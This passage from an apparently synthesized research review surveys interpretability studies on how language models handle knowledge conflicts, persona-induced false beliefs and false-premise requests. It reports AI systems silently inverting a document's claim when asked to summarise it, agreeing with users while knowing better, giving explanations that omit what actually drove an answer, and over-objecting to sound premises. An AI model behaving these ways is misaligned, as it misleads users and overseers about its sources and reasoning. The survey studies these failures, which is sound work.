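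In GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers, both copies became steadily more certain of an answer until about layer 40. After that, the copy without contradictions became even more certain, while the other became less certain as a second candidate answer gained probability. The other three models showed the same pattern in their last few layers.

Pham and colleagues then tried to switch the answer from one learned fact to the other. For each person, they selected the 30 heads that contributed most to the alternative answer and amplified them fivefold, using Li and colleagues' two-run method. This switched 84 to 99% of answers about fictional people and 48 to 78% on a dataset of real people and things. In the real-world dataset, many heads supported both competing answers, which made it harder to strengthen only one.

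If the models had heads dedicated to resolving conflicts, the same heads should matter for most of the people asked about. Pham and colleagues looked for heads that were among the top contributors in at least half of the cases and found between 5 and 27 per model. Replacing these heads' activations with those from the copy without contradictions switched only 5 to 52% of answers about fictional people and 3 to 29% of those about real subjects. When the researchers instead chose 30 heads separately for each person, the replacement switched 68 to 98% of answers about fictional people. The comparison is uneven because the shared sets were smaller, particularly in GPT-2 XL, which had only five shared heads.

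The search found no universal conflict-resolving heads. Pham and colleagues note that it was coarse and covered only attention heads, so it can't rule out a shared circuit. They think it more likely that separate circuits retrieve each fact and the stronger signal determines the answer, which would again be source competition, but with both sources in the model's weights.

### Does the model use a signal of conflict?

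Even without dedicated heads, a network could represent the conflict between two answers, and this signal could affect how closely it follows its instructions. In *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models*, Steinmetz Yalon, Goldstein and colleagues (2026) looked for such a signal while models reasoned in writing about false claims, such as "New York is the capital of France."

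To find out which answers an activation encodes, they inserted it into a separate prompt, "Sure, I'll tell you about x", in place of "x". They then let the model continue and checked whether "Paris" or "New York" appeared. Repeating this across layers gives each answer a strength φ between 0 and 1 at each position in the reasoning. The conflict score at that position is

*c* = φ₁ · φ₂ · (1 − |φ₁ − φ₂|)

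The score is high only if both answers are strong and about equally so. Two answers with strengths of 0.8 each give a score of 0.64, while strengths of 0.8 and 0.2 give 0.064.

The strengths depended on the source of the claim. In Llama-3.3-70B and Gemma-3-27B, attributing the claim to Encyclopaedia Britannica instead of an anonymous Reddit post shifted the balance towards the false answer. By contrast, Wang and colleagues had found that a user's claimed expertise barely affected smaller models.

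Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues then told Llama to resolve conflicts by trusting either the user or its own knowledge. When told to trust the user, the model adopted the false answer in 39% of cases with low conflict scores and 53% of cases with high ones. When told to trust its own knowledge, it adopted the false answer in 11% of low-scoring cases and 7% of high-scoring ones. The model therefore followed both instructions more often when conflict scores were high.

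To test for a causal effect, they took cases where the model had answered "Paris" and added activations encoding both answers throughout its reasoning, without changing the written text. This changed the answer to "New York" in 10.3% of cases when the instruction favoured the user, but in 1.4% when it favoured the model's knowledge. They argue that steering alone can't explain this gap, because the intervention was the same in both conditions.

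A simpler explanation, however, is that a model told to trust the user may already be closer to answering "New York". If "Paris" leads by 0.5 logits under that instruction and by 3 under the other, an intervention that shifts the difference by 1 toward "New York" would flip only the first answer, even if the network had no specific signal for conflict. Comparing cases with equal leads would control for this difference. Another test would raise the proposed conflict signal in cases where the model answered "New York" despite being told to trust its own knowledge. If the signal makes the model follow its instructions, the answer should change back to "Paris". Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues say that confirming a separate monitoring mechanism would require further analysis of the network.

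### What the written reasoning reveals

Many models write out their reasoning before answering, which might show why they chose the document or their own knowledge. *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) tested this with 200 questions and eight models, counting versions with and without built-in reasoning as separate models. The study examined the models' text, not their activations.

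The main comparison for obscure facts used two prompts containing the same false claim. One presented the claim after the model had already answered, and the other told the model to rely on its own knowledge. In 71 cases, a model accepted the claim under one prompt and rejected it under the other. Jeripity Venkata removed phrases such as "the document says" from the two reasoning texts and measured their similarity on a scale where identical texts score 1. The average for these cases was 0.784, compared with 0.817 when the model gave the same answer both times and 0.140 for texts about different questions.

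In one example, the false claim was that the Japanese astronomer Tsutomu Seki is a politician. Claude Sonnet 4.6 replied twice, and both times it recalled that Seki discovered comets and taught guitar. It then suggested in one reply that a different Tsutomu Seki might be a politician, and in the other it rejected the claim.

GPT-4o was the only model whose reasoning clearly differed more when its answer changed than when it stayed the same. In five pairs that Jeripity Venkata read, it stated specific facts when it had already answered the question, and expressed uncertainty when the prompt told it to rely on its own knowledge. For obscure facts, models' ratings of their own confidence correlated weakly (0.134) with whether they had known the answer beforehand.

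The similarity scores show that the facts a model recites don't indicate which source it will follow. They are weaker evidence that the reasoning as a whole is uninformative, because the phrases most likely to contain the reason for the choice were removed before the comparison. The measure also mostly reflects subject matter, so two texts about Seki can score highly even if they contradict each other. Since the two prompts gave different instructions, an accurate explanation of the change might have been that the user asked for it.

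## Playing a character with false beliefs

A prompt can also ask a model to answer as someone with false beliefs. A model playing an astronomer in 1500 should say that the Earth is at the centre of the universe, even though it would give the modern answer outside the role. The prompt may not state the false belief, in which case the model has to infer it from the character.

### A scholar of the year 1500

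In the forum post *Truth probes follow the persona, but the answer doesn't go through them*, Ghosh (2026) asked Qwen, Llama, Gemma and OLMo models to play a European scholar living in 1500. In character, the models called 41 to 89% of the period's false beliefs true, compared with 3 to 6% normally. Truth probe readings for these beliefs also shifted toward those for true statements.

This is consistent with the account in which the model's representation of truth changes, but the prompt could also change the probe readings and the answers without either affecting the other.

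Ablation can tell these apart. If the character's influence reaches the answer through the truth direction, removing that direction should bring the answers back to normal. Ghosh found that removing the truth directions reduced the character's effect by only 0 to 13%. For example, if a model accepts 5% of period falsehoods normally and 65% in character (round numbers within Ghosh's ranges), the character adds 60 percentage points. The removal would take away at most 8 of those points, leaving the rate at 57% or more instead of about 5%.

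The probe might have been reading from the wrong position, so Ghosh also tested one at the position where the model produces its answer. Its readings correlated strongly with the answers (0.82 to 0.94), but the direction it read accounted for only 1 to 18% of the character's effect. Results were similar when the models wrote full sentences, and with LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains only a small number of added weights.

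This is the most direct evidence so far for bypass, since most of the character's influence seems to reach the answer without going through the truth direction. But the character also changes the probe's output, whereas pure bypass would leave the truth signal unchanged.

Ghosh is fairly confident about the effect but less sure of the mechanism, and tested only linear probes. *From Directions to Cones* explores the possibility that networks spread information about truth over several dimensions. If they do, ablating one direction may leave the information readable, as it did in Jayabahu's game. The result is also more informative if removing the same directions changes the model's answers when it isn't playing a character. If it doesn't, those directions may have little effect on any answer, and the experiment reveals little about role-play in particular.

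### Fifteen historical characters

In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) compared two kinds of false statements, which they generated for each of 15 characters, such as Charles Darwin and Thucydides. The character would have accepted the *era-believed* statements, such as "The luminiferous aether transmits light waves" for Darwin, but would have rejected the *era-false* ones. Since both kinds are false, a probe that tracks only modern truth should score them alike.

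In Llama-3.3-70B, a system prompt alone made the model identify as the character every time. It also raised the probe's scores for era-believed statements relative to era-false ones by 0.86 on the logit scale, which multiplies the odds of "true" by about 2.4. The gap was positive for all 15 characters. But the two kinds of statement still scored close together, and the era-believed ones still scored as false.

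Sturgeon and colleagues describe role-play as shallow, while Ghosh describes probes whose readings follow the character, but both found a selective shift, so their findings are closer than their descriptions. Sturgeon and colleagues placed each statement in the user's turn and read the activations at its last token, without asking the model to judge it, whereas Ghosh's models had to judge the statements. If playing a character barely changes the truth signal in the activations and the model still speaks fluently in character, something other than that signal must be producing the words, as Ghosh's ablations suggest.

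A second probe, trained to separate era-believed from era-false statements, was 95.2% accurate. Its direction was almost exactly perpendicular to the truth direction (a cosine of −0.003). Sturgeon and colleagues conclude that the model represents what a character would endorse separately from what is true. But the era-believed statements are largely superseded theories and common misconceptions of the time, while the era-false ones include invented historical events. The probe may have learned to distinguish these kinds of claim, not what a character would endorse. A stricter test would score the same sentence about the aether for Darwin and for Thucydides, who had never heard of it.

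The researchers also tested how firmly the models held the characters' beliefs. They presented a false claim as the model's own answer, replied "Are you sure? Many experts disagree", and recorded whether the model stood by the claim. A Llama model fine-tuned on 300 in-character answers defended 14.2% of false claims believed in the character's era, compared with 64.9% of true claims the character would have accepted. It often withdrew a claim while staying in character. It drew consistent conclusions from the era's false beliefs 34.5% of the time.

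More intensive character training, which also had the model write descriptions of itself as the character, raised these figures to 62.3% and 70.1%. It also moved era-believed statements towards the true side by 0.20 more than era-false ones, on a scale where the average false statement scores 0 and the average true statement 1. With the lighter fine-tuning, the difference was below 0.04 in either direction. So training can apparently embed a character's beliefs more deeply in the model than a prompt does, although the study includes no ablations to show whether the truth direction then affects the answers.

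### When a conversation assigns the role

A model can also gradually take on a role over several turns. Lampinen and colleagues replayed conversations to Gemma-3-27B as if it had taken part in them, then asked yes-or-no questions. They supplied both possible answers in turn and read the activations at the word "Yes" or "No". For each question, they subtracted the probe's score for the false answer from its score for the true one. A negative total means the probe scores false answers higher than true ones.

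Their first test used a short exchange in which the user says it is "opposite day" and asks for reversed answers. The probe's ranking reversed too. To make the probe track the facts instead of the requested answer, they added opposite-day examples to its training data, much as Jayabahu trained a probe on both roles.

Two longer conversations reversed even the new probe's ranking. One was about the model's own consciousness, and in the other the model praises the spiritual power of chakras and ends up calling itself a god. After these conversations, the model's own answers, like the probe readings, changed mainly on the topic discussed:

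| Questions | Correct with no earlier conversation | Correct after opposite day | Correct after the consciousness conversation | Correct after the chakras conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0% | 11.8% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| Consciousness | 86.4% | 45.5% | 36.4% | not tested |
| Chakras | 77.8% | not tested | not tested | 0% |

On the consciousness questions, an answer counts as "correct" if the model denies having experiences, which is more open to dispute than the chakra answers. The 12-billion-parameter Gemma showed a weaker reversal, and the 4-billion-parameter one showed little change. Qwen3-14B showed the reversal in the opposite-day test, but it answered the harder questions too unreliably for the other tests.

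Lampinen and colleagues think the model is adapting to a role rather than changing its mind. In a scripted argument between two copies of a model, one insisting that it was conscious and the other denying it, the readings switched back and forth depending on which copy was speaking. A model persuaded by one side's arguments would presumably not switch back as soon as the other side spoke. The readings also moved partway back when the researchers ended the chakras conversation by having the model criticise its earlier replies.

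The experiments don't directly compare role-play with sincere persuasion. No user gives the model good evidence for a surprising claim and asks for its honest view, so the experiments can't show whether the activations would look different in that case. The replayed conversations also changed the readings about as much as one that Gemma took part in, so reading a transcript is apparently enough to change them, whichever explanation is right.

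The readings came after the answer appeared in the text, so they can't have caused it. A separate test steered Gemma before it answered. A direction that made it say "yes" to questions about chakras in an empty conversation made it say "no" after the long conversation. For questions about consciousness, the same kind of steering had similar effects in both settings.

### What a single premise does to a probe

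A probe's truth score for a statement can change without any character or long conversation. In *Truth-value judgment in language models*, Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024) placed one or more premises before a statement and measured how its score changed. They used Llama 2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters and two 7-billion-parameter versions of OLMo.

One question asks when New York has its shortest period of daylight. The prompt calls premises such as "New York is located in the northern hemisphere" correct or incorrect, then presents "December" or "June" as the answer. In the smaller Llama model, a probe trained without premises gave right answers an average probability of 78% when the prompt called the supporting premises correct and 59% when it called them incorrect. For wrong answers, the averages were 24% and 41%. Denying true premises therefore moved both averages towards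 50%, though right answers still scored higher than wrong ones.

A model could handle a false premise by accepting it for the sake of argument, or by ignoring what the prompt says about it and relying on its own judgement. The probes showed a mixture of the two. The instruction-tuned version of OLMo leaned more towards accepting the prompt's assertions in its later layers than the base version did.

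Much of the change in probe scores was unrelated to logic. For several probes trained without premises, an unrelated sentence or random characters changed the score about as much as the real premise did. Training on examples with premises roughly halved this effect for some probes but didn't remove it. Adarsh and colleagues likewise found that relevant text usually, but not always, changed truth representations more than random text did. Experiments on role-play therefore need a neutral comparison prompt as much as experiments on lying do.

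In the 13-billion-parameter Llama, Schouten and colleagues also pushed an affirmed premise towards "false" along the truth direction in layers 8 to 14. This lowered the probability of statements that followed from the premise by up to about ten percentage points, so the model makes some use of the direction when it relates one sentence to another. But they measured this effect along the same direction, not in the model's answers, so it is compatible with Ghosh's finding that a character's answers mostly depend on something other than this direction.

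### Three things the probe may be reading

When a probe scores a false claim as true during role-play, the model may have accepted the claim, or it may be tracking what is true in the story or what the character would say. Researchers disagree on how to label fiction. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) counts agreement with a fictional setting as a kind of truthfulness, while *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2025) treats statements about fictional places as neither true nor false. Ying and colleagues included fictional truth among five types of truth and found that probes generalized well across most of them, so a probe trained on real facts may well respond to facts in a story.

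The existing experiments separate only some of these explanations. The Earth orbited the sun in 1500 too, so when a model plays a scholar from that year, truth within the setting is a less likely explanation for a higher score on the claim that the sun orbits the Earth. The higher score suggests that the probe tracks the scholar's opinion or that the model has accepted it. Lampinen and colleagues had Gemma read science fiction, including a story about a civilization inside the sun, and found much smaller changes than after the conversations. This might mean that the probe tracks the speaker more than the story. But the user asked the questions after the story had ended, when the model may have returned to ordinary facts.

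A better test would give each possibility a different answer. Suppose the model plays Nora, a character in a story where Australia's capital is Sydney. Nora has been away for years and wrongly thinks it is Melbourne. A probe trained beforehand would score "Canberra is the capital", "Sydney is the capital" and "Melbourne is the capital", with "Perth is the capital" as a baseline. It would score them during the scene and again after the model is told that the story is over and the next questions are about the real world.

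| What the probe reads | Highest score during the scene | Highest score after the story |
|---|---|---|
| The model's view, unchanged by the story | Canberra | Canberra |
| The model's view, if it has accepted the story's claim | Sydney | Sydney |
| What is true in the story | Sydney | Canberra |
| What Nora would say | Melbourne | Canberra |

The cities would have to swap roles across versions of the story, because a model associates Sydney with Australia more strongly than it does Perth. Each version should also mention all four cities equally often. The probe's training data should include cases where the truth and the answer differ.

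The scores would still not show which information the model uses. To test that, the researchers could ask the model for the real capital, the capital in the story and the capital according to Nora, ablating the probe's direction each time. If the direction carries Nora's opinion and the model relies on it, only the third answer should change. If no answer changes, the model may produce all three without using that direction, or the ablation may not have removed enough of the information.

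## Tasks built on a false claim, and why visible responses do not reveal the mechanism

A prompt can contain a false claim without asking the model to lie or play a role. For example, a user might ask for 50 words on why Australia chose Sydney as its capital. A model that knows the capital is Canberra can correct the claim or write the piece without comment.

### Writing the piece without a correction

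In *Knowing but Not Correcting*, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested eight models on 300 requests with false premises. One request was for the features of Tesla's Model S "when it first launched in 2008", although the car reached customers in 2012. To check what a model knew, they sent it each request by itself and recorded whether it corrected the error.

They then sent up to ten versions of the request with ordinary additions, such as the user's occupation, a format, a word limit or "no disclaimers needed". They counted a correction as suppressed if the model corrected the false claim in the bare request but accepted it without hedging in at least one of these versions.

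| Model | Corrected the bare request | Of those, accepted the claim in at least one longer version |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 96.3% | 89.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 93.7% | 84.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 80.0% | 82.9% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 92.0% | 81.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.3% | 47.4% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 97.0% | 46.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 99.0% | 31.0% |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 98.7% | 19.3% |

These rates overstate the risk in any single request, because a model has up to ten chances to fail. In a separate test with one version per premise, GPT-5.1 accepted 30% of the claims and Claude 4%. A model that fails 4% of the time has about a 34% chance (1 − 0.96¹⁰) of failing at least once in ten independent tries, close to Claude's 31%.

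Another weakness is that all 300 premises in the knowledge check are false, so a model that objected to everything would get a perfect score. In *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (2026), a model told to check premises contested 74% of the false ones but also 57% of the sound ones, in one case denying that Neosporin is an antibiotic. Chen, Lin and colleagues didn't tell the models to look for errors, which makes indiscriminate objections less likely, but they would need to test requests with true premises to rule them out.

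Some false premises also concern facts a model can't know. Qwen3.5-9B accepted 68% of claims about invented product versions, compared with 28% of claims that misattributed achievements. A model doesn't know which products companies have released since its training, so accepting an unfamiliar version number may not involve a knowledge conflict.

### How the wording changes the rate

Describing the user's background raised acceptance by only 0.4 percentage points on average across six models. A length limit raised it by 8.9 points, a phrase discouraging extra comment by 10.1, and all the additions together by 32.6.

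Stronger phrases had much larger effects. With a 50-word limit, GPT-5.1 accepted 10% of the claims when the prompt did not mention comments, 18% when the prompt discouraged extra explanation, and 61% when the model was also told there was no need to verify the basics. It accepted 90% when told to state the claim as fact without caveats, but 38% when also told to ignore safety guidelines. Chen, Lin and colleagues attribute this drop to refusals learned in safety training.

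Asking a model for no caveats is nearly the same as telling it to leave out the correction, so the highest rates partly reflect compliance with that instruction. The milder phrases are better evidence that a routine task can lead a model to omit a correction. Lack of space doesn't explain the effect, since Gemini accepted 29% of the claims with a 50-word limit, 40% with a 3,000-word limit and 15% with no limit.

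Newer models' expressed beliefs still move with the user's more in tasks than in conversation. *Pander Score* (Botas, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt, 2026) measured this movement on a log-odds scale where 100 means that the model's belief moves as far as the user's. It counted only tasks in which accuracy clearly mattered. All 18 models scored higher on tasks than in conversation. Claude Fable 5 scored 1 in conversation and 19 on tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7 and 18, and GLM-5.2 scored 28 and 70.

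### Does the model register the error?

To look for a mechanism, Chen, Lin and colleagues analysed 134 false premises that Qwen3.5-9B corrected in a bare request but accepted in a longer one. At the tokens of the false claim, the activations from the two prompts had a cosine similarity above 0.99 in every layer. A measure of how unexpected those tokens were to the model correlated at 0.96 between the prompts. They conclude that the model registers the error in both prompts and, in the longer one, suppresses the correction only when it selects a response.

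Neither measurement establishes this. The model processes text from left to right, so activations at a token depend only on that token and the text before it. In the examples, the format and the instruction not to comment come after the claim, so they can't affect the activations there. The same words would therefore produce similar activations even if the model did not represent them as false. Some phrases are also more surprising than others whether or not they are true, which could explain the correlation.

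The last token of the prompt is more informative because it follows all the instructions. At that token, the activations from the two prompts overlapped in layers 3 to 7 and separated most clearly in layers 11 to 23. Compared with the bare prompt, the last token of the longer prompt attended to the false claim about 0.6 times as much in layers 3 to 11 and at least twice as much in layers 19 to 27. Information about the error might therefore reach the last position too late to affect the response, but longer instructions could also change attention for unrelated reasons. A cleaner comparison would use the same full request twice, once with "2008" and once with "2012".

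Two interventions restored some corrections. In the first, the researchers averaged the difference between bare and longer prompts over 30 separate pairs and added the resulting direction at layer 11. Qwen then corrected or at least questioned 58.2% of the claims, compared with 20.5% when told to check facts. Its accuracy on a test of knowledge and reasoning fell from 77.6% to 61.0%. Because the direction separates prompts with and without the additions, adding it may simply weaken the effect of the user's instructions, which would restore corrections whichever mechanism had prevented them.

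The second intervention added the activations of the false claim to the last position in the model's final layer. Qwen then corrected or questioned 43% of wrong details about real things but only 15% of invented events. This fits the idea that too little information about the claim reaches the point where the model chooses its response, at least when the model has learned a conflicting fact.

### Summaries that change the document's claim

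The opposite can happen when a model is asked to report what a document says. In *Emergent Unfaithfulness*, Zahraei, Singh and colleagues (2026) asked models for one-sentence summaries of 940 pairs of documents. The documents in each pair use the same text, but one presents a claim the model should accept and the other presents a conflicting claim. The summary is supposed to give the document's claim, even if that claim is false.

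The researchers sorted the summaries into eight behaviours. The examples below illustrate them using a hypothetical document that reports a study confirming that the Sun orbits the Earth.

| Behaviour | Example |
|---|---|
| Faithful | "A study confirmed that the Sun orbits the Earth." |
| Transparent disclaimer | The same summary, with a separate note that the claim is wrong |
| Hedging | "A study claims that the Sun orbits the Earth." |
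| Editorial labelling | "A study falsely concluded that the Sun orbits the Earth." |
| Appended correction | "A study confirmed that the Sun orbits the Earth. However, the Earth orbits the Sun." |
| Interpretive reframing | "In this fictional study, the Sun orbits the Earth." |
| Refusal | No summary |
| Silent inversion | "A study confirmed that the Earth orbits the Sun." |

Only the first two count as faithful. All 22 model versions were less faithful when the claim conflicted with what they should believe, by 3.8 to 32.3 percentage points. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the largest gap, from 99.0% without a conflict to 66.7% with one, but it still usually reported the claim. On contested political, moral and scientific questions, the average gap was close to zero.

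Models also failed in different ways. On topics the researchers group under safety (health misinformation, false science and social prejudice), a version of the open model Tulu-3 70B silently inverted 46.9% of the conflicting claims. Claude silently inverted 1.3% and refused in 46.6% of cases. On facts and mathematics, the same Tulu model silently inverted 10.9%.

### How much comes from alignment training

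Tulu's developers released versions from several stages of training, so Zahraei and colleagues could see when the gap appeared. In the 70-billion-parameter model, it was 4.2 points after training on example replies and rose to 31.2 points after direct preference optimization, which trains a model to prefer the better of two replies. Silent inversions on safety topics rose from 6.2% to 46.9%.

To test the role of safety training, the researchers trained their own versions of Llama-3.1-8B with and without examples of refusals, warnings and similar behaviour. Removing these examples reduced the overall gap only from 21.8 to 20.2 points. It made summaries 7.5 points more faithful on safety topics but slightly less faithful on facts and mathematics. Zahraei and colleagues therefore attribute the problem on safety topics mainly to alignment training, and changes to factual claims mainly to the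 model's knowledge.

Even the safety result is only partly about knowledge, since 282 of the 386 safety pairs concern social prejudice. A model may decline to repeat a slur against a group because it has learned not to, regardless of what it represents as true. The preference data also affect the gap, which fell from 21.6 to 10.7 points when the researchers rebuilt the preference pairs to favour faithful summaries and repeated the preference training.

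They also found a direction in Gemma-3-27B that separates documents with conflicting claims from their acceptable counterparts. Ablating it at layer 30 restored a faithful summary in 11 of 12 unfaithful cases. They call it an "override direction", but it could instead encode that the claim is false. In that case, ablation would remove the reason for the override rather than the override itself. Asking the model directly, during the ablation, whether the claim is true would help to distinguish these two interpretations.

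### Do types of response correspond to types of mechanism?

A single internal signal of disagreement could produce all eight behaviours. When Zahraei and colleagues told Gemma-3-12B not to add its own knowledge or judgement, its disclaimers about social prejudice disappeared, but the share of faithful summaries fell from 86.9% to 60.6%. The instruction blocked one way of expressing disagreement, and the model seems to have used others.

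Responses that look alike can also follow different reasoning. In *From Behavior to Mechanism*, Jalal-Kamali (2026) gave six models prompts that conflict with values they learned in training, such as a request for a cheerful reply to a grieving friend. These prompts concern values rather than facts. When DeepSeek-R1 was told to leave values out of its reasoning, all 100 of its final answers counted as compliance. Its written reasoning raised the value concern and set it aside in 83 cases, and did not mention it in the other 17.

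The models' responses differed widely. When pressured to adopt the objectionable framing, Claude Opus 4.7 refused and offered an alternative in 91% of cases, while Llama-3.3-70B did so in 12%. When asked to reveal its reasoning, GPT-5 answered but withheld the reasoning in 99 of 100 cases, which no other model did.

Jalal-Kamali could examine the internals of only one model, Llama, and studied one behaviour, asking for clarification instead of answering. Without added pressure, Llama did this on 42 of 100 requests. A probe on the last prompt token predicted which requests these would be with 0.87 accuracy, compared with 0.5 for guessing. A probe on a 1-billion-parameter Llama model that had not written the replies scored 0.72, so part of the signal comes from the ambiguity of the requests.

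Steering provides stronger evidence. On 50 held-out requests, Llama asked for clarification 40% of the time without steering, 0% with the strongest push one way, and 86% with the strongest push the other way. Ablating the direction cut clarifying questions from 21 to 9, and from 23 to 5 when the researcher swapped the training and test halves. Ablating a random direction had almost no effect.

This direction clearly influences the behaviour in Llama, but that doesn't show that each type of response has its own mechanism. To show that, researchers would need to find directions for several types of response and test whether each direction changes only one type. The Llama result also doesn't explain why Claude Opus asked for clarification even more often, on 60% of the requests.

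### Three behavioural groups with similar signals

Balp-Straffon and colleagues studied conflicts between developers' and users' instructions that allow a comparison across models. Their 41 pairs of instructions concern matters such as format and style, so they don't involve factual knowledge either. To isolate the effect of authority, the researchers compared splitting each pair between the developer's and user's messages with putting both instructions in the user's message.

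Putting an instruction in the developer's message raised compliance by 19 to 45 percentage points in three models, lowered it by 15 to 29 points in three others, and had almost no effect in the remaining two. One of these two, Gemma-3-27B, mentioned the contradiction in 34% of its replies. Its chat template merges the developer's message into the user's turn, so the model may detect the conflict but be unable to identify which message has authority.

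Despite these differences, probes could predict which instruction models from opposite groups would follow. The table compares the probes with classifiers given only the type of conflict, the style of the two messages and who gave each instruction.

| Model | Effect of the developer's message | Accuracy of the probe | Accuracy without activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Less compliance | 0.97 | 0.80 |
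| Qwen2.5-7B | Less compliance | 0.95 | 0.75 |
| gpt-oss-20b | More compliance | 0.93 | 0.77 |

Llama-3.1-8B usually ignores the developer, but its activations indicate when it will make an exception. Such a signal may not control the outcome. *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) describes a signal of reasoning errors that researchers could read but could not use to correct the reasoning. Steering helped little, and replacing activations destroyed accuracy.

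In Llama, steering with a direction averaged from four separate probes did raise compliance with the developer, from 13% to 53% of coherent replies across four types of conflict. The model can therefore follow the developer more often than it ordinarily does. Steering with the direction that best separated the two outcomes raised compliance only to 16%.

The signal may also differ between kinds of instruction. In Qwen2.5-7B, probes trained on one category of conflict averaged 0.68 within that category but 0.50 on others, no better than guessing. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) found a similar limit for circuits when models identified who receives an object in a sentence, but not when they did arithmetic. In all three models tested, the circuits used for some variants of the sentence task could not explain the model's behaviour on other variants.

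## Whether the same mechanisms appear across models

Most of the mechanisms described so far were found in experiments on one to four models, often including Llama-3.1-8B. To test whether another model shares a mechanism, researchers can check whether it behaves the same way in the same conflict, has components in a corresponding role, and changes in the same way when they intervene on those components. They can also write down their predictions beforehand so that they can't adjust the claim to fit the result.

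Models often differ even in their behaviour, which is the easiest of these to compare. Jalal-Kamali gave six models 100 prompts that told them to suppress their reasoning about a conflict of values. Claude Opus 4.7 did the task while objecting to the instruction in 17 cases and refused in 8. GPT-5 objected in 5 and refused in 16. Of the other four models, only Gemini 2.5 Pro resisted, and only once. Llama-3.3-70B, the one model whose internals Jalal-Kamali examined, never objected or refused on these prompts, so studying it can't show what produces those responses in Claude and GPT-5.

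Corresponding components are harder to find, because head 5 in layer 14 of a Llama model has no particular relationship to head 5 in layer 14 of a Gemma model. Researchers have to match heads by what they do. A base model and its instruction-tuned version are an exception, because tuning starts from the base model's weights, so each head has an obvious counterpart. *Rewired or Gated?* (Pandere and Ranka, 2026) compares three such pairs, from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, on prompts that contradict a memorised fact. The models have 3 to 4 billion parameters. Five methods, including ablation and path patching, pointed to largely the same heads in both versions, with an overlap of 0.60 to 0.82. Tuning had mainly changed how strongly those heads contributed.

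Pandere and Ranka measured the overlap between each base model and its tuned version, and therefore expect tools developed on the base model to work on the tuned one. This overlap doesn't show that Llama and Gemma resolve the conflict in the same way. The behavioural effect of tuning may not hold across models either. In their models, tuning made a short false statement much less persuasive, but Fouilhé and colleagues found no consistent effect across 31 models.

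The same intervention can have different effects across models, even on attention heads that match by one measure. In *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*, silencing the heads shared by sycophancy and factual judgement made Gemma-2-2B agree more and Qwen3-8B agree less. Baez and colleagues found that Gemma-3-12B represents factual and opinion sycophancy more jointly than Llama-3.1-8B does, and they could reduce sycophancy more effectively by accounting for this difference.

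General claims about language models are sometimes based on very few models. *Large Language Models in Resolving Contextual Knowledge Conflicts* (2026) analyses Llama-3.1-8B, repeats the main measurements on GPT-OSS-20B, and calls the shared patterns "robust, inherent behaviors of modern LLMs". The repeated measurements cover how activations separate and where they lie, but not what happens when researchers change them. Agreement between two models makes a pattern less likely to be a quirk of one, but it is only weak evidence that other models share the pattern.

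### What an intervention has to rule out

An intervention can have the same effect in two models and still have little to do with the information that researchers think they are changing. Eftekharizadeh (2026), in *What Would Falsify It?*, proposes comparing each intervention with a control that resembles it as closely as possible but lacks that information:

specificity = effect of the intervention − effect of the matched control

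The control depends on the type of evidence. If a few components account for most of an effect, they may matter for any text the model writes, so the researcher should compare them with equally important components of the same kind from the same layers. If copying activations from another run changes the answer, activations from any other run might have done the same, so the researcher should also copy from a run in which the relevant fact was different. If a direction predicts a variable, the researcher should shuffle the labels, fit a new direction in the same way, and check whether it changes the output as much as the original does.

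Eftekharizadeh applied these controls to multiple-choice questions preceded by a sentence saying that a domain expert had chosen a particular wrong option. Across three Qwen and Llama models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, the sentence raised the share of answers naming that option by 64 to 68 percentage points. When asked to explain their choice, three of the four models in the full study attributed it to the expert at most 1.8% of the time. Eftekharizadeh asked whether a model still uses the expert's choice while writing an explanation that leaves it out.

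In one model, a direction in the activations predicted the option the expert had named with an R² of 0.95, where 1 is perfect. Intervening along that direction affected the explanation more than intervening along a random direction with matching geometry. However, at most 39% of the effect could depend on what the expert had said, because a direction fitted to shuffled labels reproduced 61 to 76% of it.

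Several experiments on lying, sycophancy and documents compared the chosen heads or neurons with random ones, which may be too easy a test. In the Canberra example, a researcher could shuffle the "honest" and "lying" labels on the runs, fit a "lying direction" to the shuffled data, and steer the model with it. If this also restores "Canberra", the original result may be due more to the disturbance caused by steering than to any information about lying.

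Eftekharizadeh developed each test on one set of questions, fixed the remaining choices on another, and analysed a final set once, to avoid adjusting the method until it worked. None of the methods passed its control in the three main models. A fourth model passed on one measure, but the interventions being compared had changed its activations by different amounts. According to Eftekharizadeh, a failed control leaves the claim unestablished but doesn't show that the model doesn't use the information, since it could do so through untested components or directions.

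### Three patterns that came from the wording

Leyva-Vázquez, Matheu Pérez and Smarandache (2026), in *Internal Verdicts Track Evidence*, found three apparent signs of internal conflict in Qwen3.5-4B, then found other explanations for most of them. They used the Jacobian lens at each layer to add up the probabilities of words of support ("true", "correct"), refutation ("false", "myth") and hedging ("maybe", "unclear").

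The researchers ran 20 prompts in each condition. In the conflict prompts, a reliable source stated a fact and a weaker one denied it. In the belief prompts, a user stated a common myth. The comparison prompts were plain factual sentences. But the prompts also differed in wording. "The claim that X is" is likely to be followed by "true" or "false", while "the answer to whether X is" is likely to be followed by "depends". They therefore repeated the experiment with matching sentences.

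| Apparent sign | Control | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Refutation words become thousands of times more probable under conflict | The weaker source agrees instead | Most of the rise remains without a conflict; the conflict adds roughly a factor of ten, with marginal significance |
| Hedging words dominate when the user holds a false belief | The user holds a true belief | No significant difference at any layer |
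| Refutation words fade before the output, as if the model suppressed a verdict | The model continues the text | It states a verdict in 17 of 20 cases |

Without the rest of the model's sentence, the last pattern would have looked like answer suppression. The abstract describes all three signs as largely artefacts, but the introduction says that two of the three failed, perhaps because conflict still had a small effect on refutation words.

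A different measure did survive. With *F* as the total probability of refutation words and *T* as that of support words, the researchers calculated

*B* = log₁₀ *F* − log₁₀ *T*

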